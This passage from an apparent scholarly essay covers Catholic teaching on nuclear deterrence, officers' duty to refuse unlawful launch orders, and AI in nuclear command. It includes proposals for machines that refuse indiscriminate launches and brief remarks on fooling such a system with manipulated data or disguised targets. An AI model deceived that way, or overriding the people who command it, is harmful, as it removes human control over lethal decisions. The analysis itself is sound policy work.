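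Targeting plans and drills could also be part of a bluff, but the screening of crews shows that the government needs people who would fire. That was as true in 1982 as in 2014, so this argument cannot explain why deterrence was acceptable in 1982 but no longer acceptable by 2014.

Some of the paper's practical arguments are weaker. One is that nuclear weapons have not protected their owners from terrorism or conventional war. But the American bishops had accepted nuclear weapons mainly to prevent nuclear attacks, and by 1993 only for that purpose, so these failures do not show that deterrence failed at what the bishops had accepted it for. Accidents and false alarms are more relevant because they could start a nuclear war that neither side had chosen, which fear of retaliation does little to prevent.

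### Francis and possession

Pope Francis sent the same conference a message saying that deterrence and the threat of mutual destruction "cannot be the basis for an ethics of fraternity". He asked for a ban on nuclear weapons and condemned the money spent on them, but only the accompanying paper called possession immoral. Nebel and Giudetti therefore read too much into the message when they conclude that it settled the Church's position that possession is never legitimate.

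According to a list kept by Pax Christi, Pope Francis wrote in March 2017 to the United Nations conference negotiating a treaty to prohibit nuclear weapons. That November, at a Vatican symposium on disarmament, he said that the threat to use the weapons and their "very possession" should be "firmly condemned". At Hiroshima, on 24 November 2019, he said that possessing them was immoral, as he had already said of using them. On the flight home he told reporters that this belonged in the Catechism because an accident or a leader's madness could destroy humanity.

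That reason concerns risk, which McMahan also thought was the real objection to deterrence. John Paul II had already warned of this risk in 1982. Francis seems to have judged that after almost forty years it was no longer worth taking, though he did not estimate the danger of keeping the weapons or of giving them up.

Taken literally, his words would condemn even a government that is partway through destroying its warheads. The 2017 treaty, which the Holy See has ratified, suggests that he did not mean this. A nuclear state may join before it has disarmed if it immediately takes its weapons off operational status and then destroys them by an agreed deadline. Cardinal Krol's toleration had left unclear what missile crews should do while governments negotiated. Under the treaty, they would stand down the day their country joined.

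### Leo XIV

Leo XIV, who became pope in May 2025, has continued in the same direction. In *Message for the LIX World Day of Peace*, Leo XIV (2025) wrote that nuclear deterrence is based on "the irrationality of relations between nations", which rest on fear and force when they should rest on law, justice and trust. Strategists usually present deterrence as an appeal to the enemy's reason. Both descriptions can be true if each government responds sensibly to the others but the arrangement they produce together is irrational, much as everyone in a crowd may stand on tiptoe and nobody see any better. If that is what Leo means, he is criticising the arrangement, and it is less clear what any one government should do about it by itself.

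*Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) is Leo XIV's first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching. He signed it on 15 May and released it on 25 May (The Pillar, *Magnifica humanitas*, 2026). It is mainly about artificial intelligence, including weapons that use it, but it also discusses nuclear deterrence, which Leo treats as an "erroneous belief" in paragraph 194. In paragraph 204 he discusses the idea of an armed equilibrium, which recalls the "balance" that John Paul II included in his description of acceptable deterrence.

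Calling a belief erroneous is different from saying that the people who act on it have a murderous intention, and in this respect Leo is closer to Benedict than to the Vienna paper. A false belief about safety is serious when millions of lives depend on it, but governments can use evidence to dispute that the belief is false, and historians still disagree about whether deterrence has prevented a war.

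The Holy See made the same case to governments that spring, at a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the main nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. According to BusinessDay, its delegation warned that deterrence and the modernising of arsenals were making the world more dangerous, and quoted Leo's view that peace cannot rest on fear. On 1 May the Holy See (2026) urged every state that had not yet done so to join the prohibition treaty, and called for disarmament "rather than perpetuating deterrence". In September Leo was due to visit France, whose bishops had in 1983 defended a threat against cities. The Vatican's programme for the visit, *Apostolic Journey of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to France* (2026), published in August, scheduled an address at the Élysée Palace for the first morning.

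### Did the acceptance expire?

The Church may have withdrawn its acceptance because the conditions were not met, or because it now thinks deterrence is wrong even if they are. The difference would matter if every nuclear state signed a verifiable plan to eliminate its weapons over twenty years but kept them on alert in the meantime. If the Church objected only because the conditions were not met, it could accept deterrence again, since deterrence would then be a step towards disarmament. If it has changed its principle, it would still consider the weapons on alert as wrong as before. Only a change of principle would mean that John Paul II was mistaken in 1982.

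The Holy See usually says that its conditional acceptance of deterrence expired, as Migliore did in 2005. This fits the history a little awkwardly, because John Paul II accepted deterrence when the arsenals were still growing, and his successors rejected it after governments had destroyed most of the warheads. Anyone who defends the Holy See's account must say that the number of weapons was never the main test, and that the acceptance expired because the commitment to reach zero failed. The American bishops said something like this in 1993, but John Paul II had not made it explicit.

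There is also good evidence of a change. Francis attached no condition to his condemnation of possession, and the argument about drills and screening would apply even to a disarming state that kept its crews ready to fire. The Vienna paper and Francis's message also cite the rule against causing unnecessary suffering and the effects of radiation on survivors, which would be no less cruel if a treaty set a timetable for disarmament.

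Reichberg, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reassessed the morality of deterrence in support of the Vienna paper. He reports the paper's explanation that its difference from earlier teaching is "more apparent than substantive" and results from changed circumstances. He finds it natural that the Church should think less well of deterrence after so little progress, and adds that the same principles can lead to different judgements when the facts change. This is the expiry reading, but most of his own argument concerns features deterrence has always had.

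Reichberg first considers the use of nuclear weapons. Besides discrimination and proportionality, he applies a rule from the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 that protects soldiers by forbidding weapons that cause more suffering than their military purpose requires. This rule is one reason why armies may not use poison gas. Reichberg thinks that, because of radiation, even small nuclear weapons may violate it. If so, he could condemn the strikes on remote tank columns that O'Brien and Langan thought permissible, even though they would kill no civilians. However, while the case against a nuclear strike is very strong if conventional weapons could stop the tanks, a commander could argue that the suffering was necessary if nothing else could. Reichberg allows that some minimal use might pass all three tests, but he thinks this implausible and expects that such use would weaken the long-standing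 taboo on nuclear weapons.

He then argues that a threat cannot be much better than the act it threatens. He accepts David Gauthier's link between forming the intention to retaliate and carrying it out, but reasons from the act back to the intention. Since massive retaliation would be wrong, forming the intention is wrong too. Gauthier later decided that a rational person could not sincerely make an "apocalyptic threat". Against Ramsey, Reichberg argues that double effect can excuse civilian deaths only if the attack that causes them is itself permissible. If a nuclear strike on an army is already wrong, double effect cannot excuse the civilian deaths it causes.

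Anyone who accepts this argument must conclude that the deterrent of 1982 was wrong too, because it does not depend on what governments did afterwards. Yet Reichberg also says that states must renounce the weapons together, because no responsible government could expose itself to nuclear blackmail by disarming alone. He condemns the threat as firmly as Finnis, Boyle and Grisez did but, unlike them, leaves governments time to negotiate, so in practice he stays closer to conditional acceptance than his argument implies.

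The withdrawal probably involved both a failed condition and a new view of deterrence. The Church's rule against intending to massacre civilians has not changed since the Council, and its acceptance of deterrence expired in the sense that the stated condition failed by any demanding standard. But in explaining the withdrawal, the Holy See came to a different view of what deterrence involves, and since 2014 it has relied on arguments that would forbid renewing the acceptance even if disarmament resumed. Popes have not said openly that their predecessor was wrong, and they may not think so.

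### What paragraph 192 rejects

In paragraph 192 of the encyclical, Leo raises a wider question about just-war theory itself. Catholic News Service's *Encyclical* (2026) reported that he had questioned whether the Church's centuries-old framework "remains valid in modern warfare". Francis had written in 2020 that it had become very difficult to invoke the old criteria to speak of a "just war". The dispute is about whether Leo was abandoning the theory or objecting to how governments use it to justify their wars.

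Whether the Church still accepts just war theory matters for nuclear weapons because its case against them relies on the theory's rules of discrimination and proportionality. If it rejected the whole theory, it would need another explanation of why bombing a city is worse than bombing a tank column. It would also have to say whether it was now pacifist, a question Ramsey put to the Methodist bishops.

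On a narrower reading, Leo avoids this. Just-war theory contains both permissions and restrictions, so a pope could doubt that any modern war meets the conditions for starting one and still hold that soldiers may never attack civilians. In his peace message five months earlier, Leo XIV complained that the logic of confrontation now goes "far beyond the principle of legitimate defense", which implies that such a principle exists and that governments are exceeding it. This fits the narrower reading better, though it does not settle what he meant in the encyclical. On that reading, a country may still defend itself, and the argument over nuclear weapons is about which means it may use.

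### Those who would keep a limited deterrent

Some secular writers still think that a state can defend itself justly with nuclear weapons if it changes its plans for using them. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), proposes five principles for the United States:

1. Aim at an adversary's military power and senior leaders, never at the population.
2. Never use or plan to use a nuclear weapon against a target that conventional weapons could destroy.
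3. Never threaten civilians in reprisal, even if the enemy has attacked American or allied civilians.
4. Stop hinting at nuclear retaliation for biological or cyber attacks, and rely on making such attacks fail.
5. Work in good faith towards eventual disarmament.

These principles answer several complaints about the bishops' letter. Sagan says what a government may target, which the bishops did not. His second principle would remove many targets from the war plan, because accurate conventional missiles can now destroy things that once required a nuclear warhead. It also partly meets Reichberg's point about unnecessary suffering, since it permits a nuclear weapon only where nothing less destructive would work. The weakest part is the permission to target leaders. They usually live and work in capital cities, so a strike on them could recreate the problem of the sixty targets in Moscow, and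 it might kill the only people able to order a ceasefire.

Joseph Nye, a political scientist and former American official, had offered a looser set of maxims in *Nuclear Ethics* (1986). He held that self-defence is a just but limited cause, that nobody should treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons, and that governments should minimise harm to innocent people, reduce the near-term risk of nuclear war and rely less on nuclear weapons over time. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023), he thought the basic dilemma was the same. Nuclear weapons had to be usable enough to deter, but if they were too easy to use they might start the war they were meant to prevent.

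Nye judges a policy by its motives, means and consequences together, so for him strength in two of these can outweigh a failing in the third. The Catholic writers cannot accept this when the means is killing innocent people. Nye's maxim about harm to the innocent requires a government to keep that harm low, but does not by itself forbid any act absolutely. Sagan's rule against reprisals is an absolute prohibition, which makes his proposal a more serious challenge to the Holy See's position than Nye's.

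A common objection to all such limits is that a government could not honestly keep them and still deter an enemy. Reichberg cites David Lonsdale, who argued in 2012 that the American bishops had restricted nuclear threats so tightly that no enemy would believe those threats. Lonsdale concluded that the Church should endorse a more robust deterrent, including limited use on the battlefield. A government that saw the same weakness might instead announce Sagan's principles and let officials hint that it would not follow them in a war. Encouraging the enemy to doubt its limits in this way would bring it closer to the kind of bluff that Ramsey gave up.

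Sagan can reply that limits may make a threat more credible. An enemy may doubt that an American president would burn a city full of children, especially if the president expected to lose an American city in return, but more readily believe that he would destroy an invading army. This is a good reply if the enemy values his army and his own power above all else. It is less reassuring to a government facing an enemy who would sacrifice both, the case that led Ramsey to the bluff. That government could keep Sagan's limits only by accepting that they might fail to deter a few enemies.

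Sagan also gives no reason to keep even a well-designed force forever. A government that adopted his first four principles but kept a thousand warheads indefinitely would have a more discriminate deterrent than the one the American bishops judged in 1983. It would still not meet his fifth principle or the condition John Paul II set in 1982.

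## From officers who may refuse an order to machines built to refuse it

A government that adopted Scott Sagan's limits would still have to keep them in a war, when it would be most tempted to break them. It could rely on its officers to refuse a forbidden order, or it could build the refusal into the missile launch system. American law already requires officers to refuse some orders, although the armed forces have put far more effort into making launch crews reliable. Refusal by a machine is only a proposal, as far as the public knows.

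### What a launch crew checks

An American land-based missile crew consists of two officers in an underground control centre. When a launch order arrives, they decode it, compare it with codes from a locked safe and turn their keys together. They practise this in simulators until it is routine, and the Air Force screens them for anything that might make them unreliable. Five crews share control of a squadron of fifty missiles, and any two crews can launch the missiles, so one crew's refusal does not prevent a launch if two others obey.

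This procedure establishes that an order is genuine but not that it is lawful, and the crew generally do not know what their missiles will hit. In late 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam and was training as a missile officer in California, asked how he could be sure that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and told him that he had no need to know. In 1975 a board recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership.

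Hering wanted an assurance that somebody would check the president's judgement as carefully as his crew would check the codes, but he had not refused to launch. The Air Force had reason to worry, because an officer who waits for such an assurance may wait too long. But if a service removes people for asking, it will end up with officers like Air Commodore Magill, who was ready to press the button.

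### The duty to disobey

The law supports an officer who refuses, within limits. Colangelo (2018), in *The Duty to Disobey Illegal Nuclear Strike Orders*, traces the duty to the Nuremberg trials. Under their charter, acting on a superior's orders did not free a defendant from responsibility, though it might reduce his sentence. Colangelo reasons that if obeying an order can make a soldier a war criminal, the soldier must have a duty to refuse it. He quotes Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces. Kehler wrote in 2016 that American soldiers are "bound to question (and ultimately refuse) illegal orders".

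The duty covers only orders that are "manifestly unlawful", or clearly illegal in the wording of the American manual, which gives the examples of firing on the shipwrecked and killing helpless prisoners. Colangelo says that military command would break down if subordinates second-guessed orders that were merely open to legal argument, so the International Criminal Court and the American military both set this higher standard. An order does not meet it if a soldier has to weigh up the situation to tell that the order is unlawful.

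An order to destroy a city in order to kill its people would meet this standard. Colangelo goes further and argues that if conventional weapons could achieve much the same military objective near a civilian population, an order to use nuclear weapons instead would most likely be manifestly illegal. This is close to Sagan's second principle and makes a good rule for planners. But it fits badly with the standard Colangelo describes, because nobody can tell whether a conventional missile would have been enough without weighing the situation. Two officers underground could not make that judgment, though a general with maps and a list of available missiles might. Colangelo partly concedes this when he says that only people with enough information to refuse can be liable.

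The law is also unclear about retaliation, which matters more for deterrence. A belligerent reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act that a state commits to make an enemy stop breaking the law. Colangelo thinks a nuclear reprisal would still be illegal, but that the doctrine might give those who carried it out a defence. A crew ordered to destroy Moscow after Washington had been destroyed could therefore be unsure of its legal position. In 1983 the American bishops told Christians never to carry out such an order, and they made no exception for reprisals.

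In November 2017, while Congress was debating President Trump's authority to order a nuclear strike, two generals described how they thought a refusal would go. Kehler told a Senate committee that if he had doubted the legality of an order, he would have said that he was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen next, Kehler said he did not know. A few days later General John Hyten, who then held Kehler's old post, told a conference in Halifax, Nova Scotia, that he would tell the president if an order was illegal. Hyten said the president would then ask what would be legal, and they would work out other options.

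Both generals were describing a conversation with the president before any order reaches a crew. It happens only if the president is willing, since he needs nobody's consent to give the order. Hyten's version also ends with a different, possibly lawful strike rather than no strike.

### What troops say they would do

*4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025), published in The Conversation, provides some evidence about the rest of the armed forces. It reports a survey of 818 active-duty American troops, which the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst conducted between 13 and 30 June 2025. Only 9 per cent said that they would obey any order, while 9 per cent did not know and 2 per cent had no comment. UMass Amherst (2025) describes the remaining 80 per cent as understanding their moral and legal duty. When asked to describe an unlawful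 order, troops most often mentioned harming civilians (26 per cent).

The answers were less reassuring when the researchers asked about a specific order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city. Among troops who received this question first, 69 per cent said they would obey. Among those who had first thought about and commented on the duty to disobey unlawful orders, 56 per cent said they would.

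Some of them may have imagined a military target in the city, or an enemy who had struck first. The results are preliminary, and they cover troops in general, not missile crews, whom the Air Force selects and trains to launch. Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, says in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders* that whether troops would really disobey is "a murkier question". Still, a little reflection on the duty seems to have lowered obedience by 13 percentage points, which suggests that training could lower it too.

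Refusals by officers would not be enough to protect a city. Suppose that missile officers obeyed at the rates in the survey and that each decided independently. At 69 per cent, the chance that both officers in a crew would obey is 0.69 × 0.69, or about 48 per cent, and the chance that at least two of the five crews in a squadron would launch is about 78 per cent. At 56 per cent, those chances fall to about 31 per cent and 50 per cent. In practice, officers would not decide independently. The Conversation cites research by the criminologist Eva Whitehead, who found that when some troops disobey, others more easily find the courage to join them.

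Senior officers seem willing to use their own judgement, at least in principle. Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation* reports a survey of 221 officers, most from the Army, at three American war colleges. The majority thought officers should exercise moral discretion when needed.

Politicians can make refusal harder. In November 2025, several members of Congress, all veterans of the military or the intelligence services, urged troops in a video to refuse unlawful orders. According to the *Fact Sheet* from POGO, a Washington watchdog group, the president accused them of sedition and the Department of Defense announced an investigation of one senator. The law had not changed, but an officer deciding whether to rely on it would have noticed the reaction.

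### What machines do in nuclear command

Since the 1960s the United States has fitted many of its nuclear weapons with electronic locks, called permissive action links, which prevent a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. Like the crew's procedure, the lock checks whether the order is genuine but not what the target is. A machine built to refuse indiscriminate attacks would have to check the target as well, and there is no public evidence that any state has built one.

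Governments also show little sign of handing the decision to launch to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American lieutenant general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear communications or its formal decision-making. He worries more about the surrounding systems. He expects intelligence sensors, conventional weapons and decision aids to use AI, so a leader may not know how much AI has shaped his beliefs about an attack. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up decisions but would keep it subordinate to people.

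AI Frontiers' commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (June 2026) argues that leaders will not delegate nuclear launch to AI because they dislike giving up important decisions. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence, though a government is unlikely to advertise a secret project to automate its arsenal.

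Several governments have promised to keep people in charge. In a 2022 paper for the United Nations, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi made a non-binding agreement that AI must not replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch. Section 1638 of the American defence act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop. According to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Delegating Destruction* (2026), Russia has made no such pledge.

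Governments were thinking of machines that launch weapons when they made these promises, and it is not clear how the promises apply to a machine that refuses to launch them. Such a machine could never start a nuclear war on its own. But if it blocked an order that a president had properly given, the president would lose some control over the weapons, and the 2022 pledge covers carrying out a decision as well as making it.

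### A launch system without reluctance

Strategists have usually been more interested in the opposite kind of machine, one built to make an attack certain, which Kavka mentioned as a remedy for threats that nobody believes. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a leader can commit himself to a nearly suicidal attack by giving a computer control of the launch, much as a driver playing chicken might throw his steering wheel out of the car. Neither the risk of retaliation nor the prospect of a massacre would stop a computer unless someone had programmed it to take them into account.

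The Soviet Union built a partly automated launch system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the Soviet leaders, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a bunker. The launch therefore still depended on a person, who might have refused.

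Schwartz and Horowitz tested their argument with an imaginary crisis in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin would make the final decision, and in the other Russia's AI would launch automatically when it detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions British and American intelligence has confirmed the order, and in the second the system is on.

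They ran the first study in September 2023 with 800 British citizens. On average, people who read about the automated system thought Russia was about 12 percentage points more likely to carry out its threat than those who read the other version did. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 11 per cent of the other group. They also thought an accidental launch was about 13 points more likely.

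The second study, of about 1,060 people, left out the statements about who would make the final decision. Automation again made the threat more believable but had no statistically significant effect on whether people wanted to back down. The third study tested both versions on 117 British members of parliament. They were about nine points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, yet they put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons at about 39 per cent in both versions.

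The result for the members of parliament fits poorly with the theory that automation works mainly by making threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain of their estimates for the automated system, or may have thought it would give them a better excuse for backing down. Both explanations are plausible, but the study cannot show which is right.

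In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the effects meaningful but modest and advise NATO countries not to build such systems. They acknowledge that a real government would have trouble proving it had one. It probably wouldn't share the source code, in case the enemy found a weakness, and it would have a reason to bluff.

Their argument that removing human reluctance makes a threat more believable might also work in reverse. A promise to spare cities might be more believable if the state's weapons were unable to attack them, because an angry leader could not break it. The experiments did not test this, and the promise would be at least as hard to prove as the threat. An enemy could not easily tell whether the limit was really in the software, whether a technician could quickly delete it, or whether the state had kept other missiles without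 it.

### The case for robots that refuse

Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, argue that future robots should refuse some human orders, and treat nuclear launch as the most extreme case. They start from the legal duty to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians in an attack. They argue that if a machine could reliably catch unlawful orders, this duty would require commanders to use it and respect its refusals. They compare such a machine to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's mistake.

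They would divide the work among several independent systems, each with a single task. The robot would keep verifying the target and recalculating whether the expected harm to civilians was proportionate. It would also look for signs that the order came from a human failing such as revenge or self-preservation. It would refuse any order that broke the law of war, as well as lawful orders that showed evidence of human error.

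Checking the target is sensible, but checking for revenge would be a mistake in a nuclear force. A president who has just lost a city will probably want revenge, and he may still want it when he orders a strike on remote silos that are about to fire again. As Stein told Vice-Admiral Gretton, a person's motive is different from what he intends to do. A bad motive does not make a discriminate attack indiscriminate. A machine that refused every vengeful order might never retaliate, so it would do little to deter an enemy who knew this.

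Grimal and Pollard also assume that future machines will be capable enough to count, at first sight, as conscious. This seems more than the job requires. A simpler device that did not know why killing people was wrong could still compare the aim points in an order with a map of where people live, estimate the deaths, and block the launch if they exceeded a limit that people had set in advance.

Some commentators, as Grimal and Pollard note, object that disobeying an unlawful order takes agency and nuanced reasoning. That is true of borderline cases, such as an airfield beside a small town, where someone has to judge how much the target is worth, but less true of an order to destroy a city. The legal standard of manifest unlawfulness is meant to let an ordinary soldier recognise such an order without much reasoning, and a machine limited to these cases would have a much easier task than the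 robot Grimal and Pollard describe. Its designers would still have to choose a standard, because countries differ. American soldiers may disobey only clearly unlawful orders, whereas German soldiers must also consider whether an order respects human dignity and serves a military purpose.

### Error, deception and command

Schwartz and Horowitz cite the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic anti-stall system as the cause of fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, which makes the comparison with such systems less reassuring. A refusing machine could fail by blocking a legitimate order or by letting an indiscriminate one through. Engineers would also find it hard to test, because there has never been a nuclear war between nuclear powers to supply realistic data.

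The machine might also make its crew less careful. People tend to trust automated systems too much, and an officer might assume that any order the machine did not block must be acceptable. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack that was not happening. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not report it to his superiors. Schwartz and Horowitz fear that the next officer in his position might trust the machine. A check on targets would not have helped much that night, because a Soviet strike on remote American silos could have passed it and still started a nuclear war by mistake.

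An enemy could try to deceive the machine. AI Frontiers says that no AI could be trusted with nuclear decisions unless opponents could not influence it by manipulating its data, and that such protection has proved very difficult to achieve. Clark had feared that the Soviets would move their forces into cities. Against a machine that refused to attack cities, they might only have to make a missile base look like a town. The designers could prevent this by having the machine rely on a map stored in peacetime and cut off from outside data, but the map would gradually go out of date.

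The machine's own side could deceive it too. A government that wanted to destroy a city could enter a list of command posts and barracks inside it, like the sixty targets in Moscow. The machine would therefore have to count the people near all the targets in the attack, whatever the planners called those targets. If it assessed one missile at a time, it might approve sixty strikes that together destroyed the city.

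The hardest question about command is who could override a refusal. If the president could, the machine would only delay and warn him. If nobody could, a software fault might leave the country unable to fire. The government could require a second official to agree to an override, but that official would need the independence that the Air Force had not wanted in Hering. Any of these limits would last only as long as the government wanted, because whoever controls the software can change it, and could do so much faster than the Air Force removed Hering, which took about two years.

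### Deciding and declining

Leo XIV discusses AI in war in paragraphs 197 to 200 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI*, a commentary from the American bishops' conference (USCCB), quotes his statement in paragraph 198 that moral judgement "cannot be reduced to calculation". Leo reasons that such judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person, and he concludes that it is "not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". This rules out the automated launch system that Schwartz and Horowitz describe. But in the same paragraph he sees value in AI models that set "appropriate boundaries", and a machine that can only refuse to launch looks more like a boundary than a decision to kill.

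An automated launch system can start an attack when its sensors detect something, without any further human order. A refusing machine can only allow or block an attack that a person has ordered, so it can never kill anyone a person has not already decided to attack.

People choose both the limit that a refusing machine applies and the conditions under which an automated system launches, so the claim that people keep the moral judgement does not distinguish the two. The better argument is that if a machine wrongly refuses, people may still be able to think again, call someone or find another way to stop the enemy, whereas they cannot recall a missile that a machine has wrongly launched.

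If the machine wrongly blocks a strike on a silo, the missile inside could destroy a city, and nobody could undo that either. The enemy would have done the killing, but the designers would have known that this could happen. Leo's phrase "otherwise irreversible" might cover such a refusal, which is a reason to confine the machine to clear cases and to make a named person responsible for the limit it applies.

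The difference between deciding on an attack and declining to carry one out could also disappear once the machine was in use. Hyten expected to answer an illegal order by helping the president find a legal one. If a machine replied to a blocked order with a list of acceptable targets, it too would be helping to choose who died. And if officers came to fire at whatever the machine let through, the lack of an objection from it would in practice decide whether they fired. To prevent this, the designers would have to make it unable to suggest targets, and commanders would have to tell their crews that they might still have to refuse an order the machine had passed.

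## What each position implies for a force that would refuse indiscriminate attacks

Almost everyone who argued about deterrence assumed that somebody would carry out an order to attack. Wharton imagined operators who meant to fire only at legitimate targets, and Kavka examined a policy of striking only remote military targets, but neither considered a machine that would block attacks on anything else. We can only infer what Anscombe, Ramsey or the popes would say about such a machine from what they wrote about other forces, and they might not all have accepted our inferences.

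Much depends on what the missiles can hit and who knows about the refusal. Four imaginary forces cover the main possibilities:

1. The *open city force* has missiles that can destroy only cities. Its executors would refuse to fire them at one, and the enemy knows this.
2. The *secret city force* has the same missiles and the same executors, but the enemy does not know about the refusal.
3. The *discriminate force* can also strike armies in the field and remote bases. Its executors would carry out those attacks but refuse indiscriminate ones, and the enemy knows this.
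4. The *override force* is the discriminate force with a procedure that lets senior officials cancel a refusal.

In *The Logic of Deterrence*, Kenny took seriously an idea similar to the open city force. He thought that weapons nobody would fire were consistent with the theory of deterrence, because a deterrent has to influence the enemy's reasoning beforehand, and retaliation cannot make it work after it has failed. But he also thought the weapons might stop deterring once their owner announced that he would never use them.

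### How much doubt a deterrent needs

Suppose an attacker would gain 50 units from an invasion. He expects to lose 20 units to discriminate retaliation. He also fears a 10 per cent chance that the war will end in a strike on his cities, in which he would lose 1,000. This risk adds 0.1 × 1,000, or 100, to his expected loss. The total is 120, so he does not invade.

He then learns that his opponent's executors would refuse to attack a city. If he believes the refusal will hold with probability *r*, his expected loss becomes 20 + 100(1 − *r*). This falls below his gain of 50, and deterrence fails, once *r* exceeds 0.7. A force that can hit only cities cannot retaliate discriminately, so against it his expected loss is only 100(1 − *r*), and deterrence fails once *r* exceeds 0.5.

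| Believed chance that the refusal will hold (*r*) | Expected loss against a discriminate force | Expected loss against a city force |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, and different ones would move the threshold a long way. At *r* = 0.7 the attacker faces only a 3 per cent chance of losing his cities, but this is enough to cancel his gain because the cities matter far more to him than the invasion. If he valued them at 10,000 units, he would have to be more than 97 per cent sure of the refusal before he attacked. If he moved his best units into cities, so that he would lose only 5 from discriminate retaliation, deterrence would fail once *r* exceeded 0.55. A discriminate force that could inflict a loss of 60 would deter him even if he were certain of the refusal.

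The calculation uses only the attacker's belief about *r*. Against the secret city force, he believes that *r* is 0 and expects to lose 100, even though the executors are certain to refuse.

It may also matter whether people or machines would carry out the order. Suppose it would go to ten submarines, any one of which could destroy a city, and each crew would refuse with probability 0.95. If the crews decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.6, so even a very scrupulous navy would still deter. If all ten submarines carry the same software, which either works everywhere or fails everywhere, *r* is 0.95, the attacker's expected loss falls to 25, and the force deters him less.

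An override restores some of the attacker's fear. Suppose the refusal always holds unless someone overrides it, and the attacker thinks that leaders who wanted to strike a city would do so with probability *v*. His expected loss is 20 + 100*v*, so the force deters him only if *v* is above 0.3. In this example, the override strengthens deterrence only by making him think that its owners might use it to burn his cities.

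Real governments may not calculate like this. Kavka contrasts an enemy who attacks whenever he calculates even the slightest gain with one who would be deterred by the mere possibility of significant nuclear retaliation. Making the threat larger and more certain helps only against the first kind of enemy, and Kavka thought the nuclear adversaries of his day were much closer to the second. If he was right, the discriminate force might deter them even at values of *r* where the calculation implies it should fail.

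### Planning a massacre that nobody would carry out

A president who has approved plans to destroy Moscow, not knowing that his crews would refuse, intends murder by Anscombe's standard, because he has chosen a massacre as his means and only other people's consciences would prevent it. The philosopher Barrie Paskins, quoted in Kenny's *The Logic of Deterrence*, grants that someone who planned to beat a man up but failed has less to reproach himself with afterwards than if he had succeeded. But Paskins thinks that someone still deciding what to do cannot honestly ask whether planning the beating would be less immoral than giving it.

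A president who knows the force will refuse is in a different position. In a 1983 reply in *The Times*, which Kenny also quotes, Bishop B. C. Butler argued that a person cannot intend an act if he is certain that the occasion for it will never arise. Butler was thinking of an enemy attack that would certainly never come, but the point seems to hold for an order that nobody will carry out. If so, a president who orders an attack on a city, knowing that the force will refuse, is not trying to destroy the city.

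So the leaders of the open city force do not intend murder, provided that they have accepted its refusal to carry out indiscriminate attacks. If they tell engineers to remove the block, or quietly replace scrupulous officers with obedient ones, they are taking steps towards a massacre and again intend murder. A leader who does neither but wishes he could destroy Moscow is guilty of a murderous wish. Anscombe would think badly of him, but the argument about wrongful intentions is about what people resolve to do.

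The leaders of the secret city force do not intend a massacre either. They are deceiving the enemy, and Anscombe does not say in her writings on war whether that deception would be permissible. If the crews do not know about the refusal, the leaders are also responsible for what they have led the crews to intend.

Anscombe would probably not let anyone shift responsibility to the machine. In *War and Murder* she says that a private person defending his own life may not shoot to kill, lay poison or set lethal man-traps. She lists traps alongside shooting, which suggests that someone who arranges for a device to kill has chosen the killing. On this view, a general whose missile destroys a town because the machine failed to block it cannot plead that the machine allowed it, since he chose the target. Kavka is more lenient. He thinks a person who sets up an automatic retaliator intends at most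 to risk starting a physical process that may end in a massacre.

The override force is the hardest of the four for her position, because its leaders can have a city destroyed. Whether they intend this depends on how they mean to use the override. An official might need one because the machine's map is out of date and shows a town that its inhabitants have abandoned, in which case he corrects a fact without changing the rule. An override that lets him order the attack even though the town is full of people has no innocent use. A government that kept one "just in case" would be keeping murder as an option, which Kenny thought as wrong as intending it.

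### What the crews believe

Ramsey's moral reason for giving up the bluff in 1973 was that innocent leaders would be relying on thousands of subordinates who were prepared to murder. The open city force and the discriminate force both meet this objection, as long as the crews know about the refusal. No crew member then has to be ready to fire on a city, and a commander can praise the crews for their scruples without undermining the policy.

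If the crews of the secret city force have themselves resolved to refuse, their intentions are innocent, but thousands of people must keep the secret, and Ramsey had come to think that an enemy would find out. The secret is safer if a machine would block the launch without the crews' knowledge. But the crews would still rehearse the destruction of cities and intend to carry it out, so Ramsey's complaint against their leaders would stand even though no missile could leave its silo.

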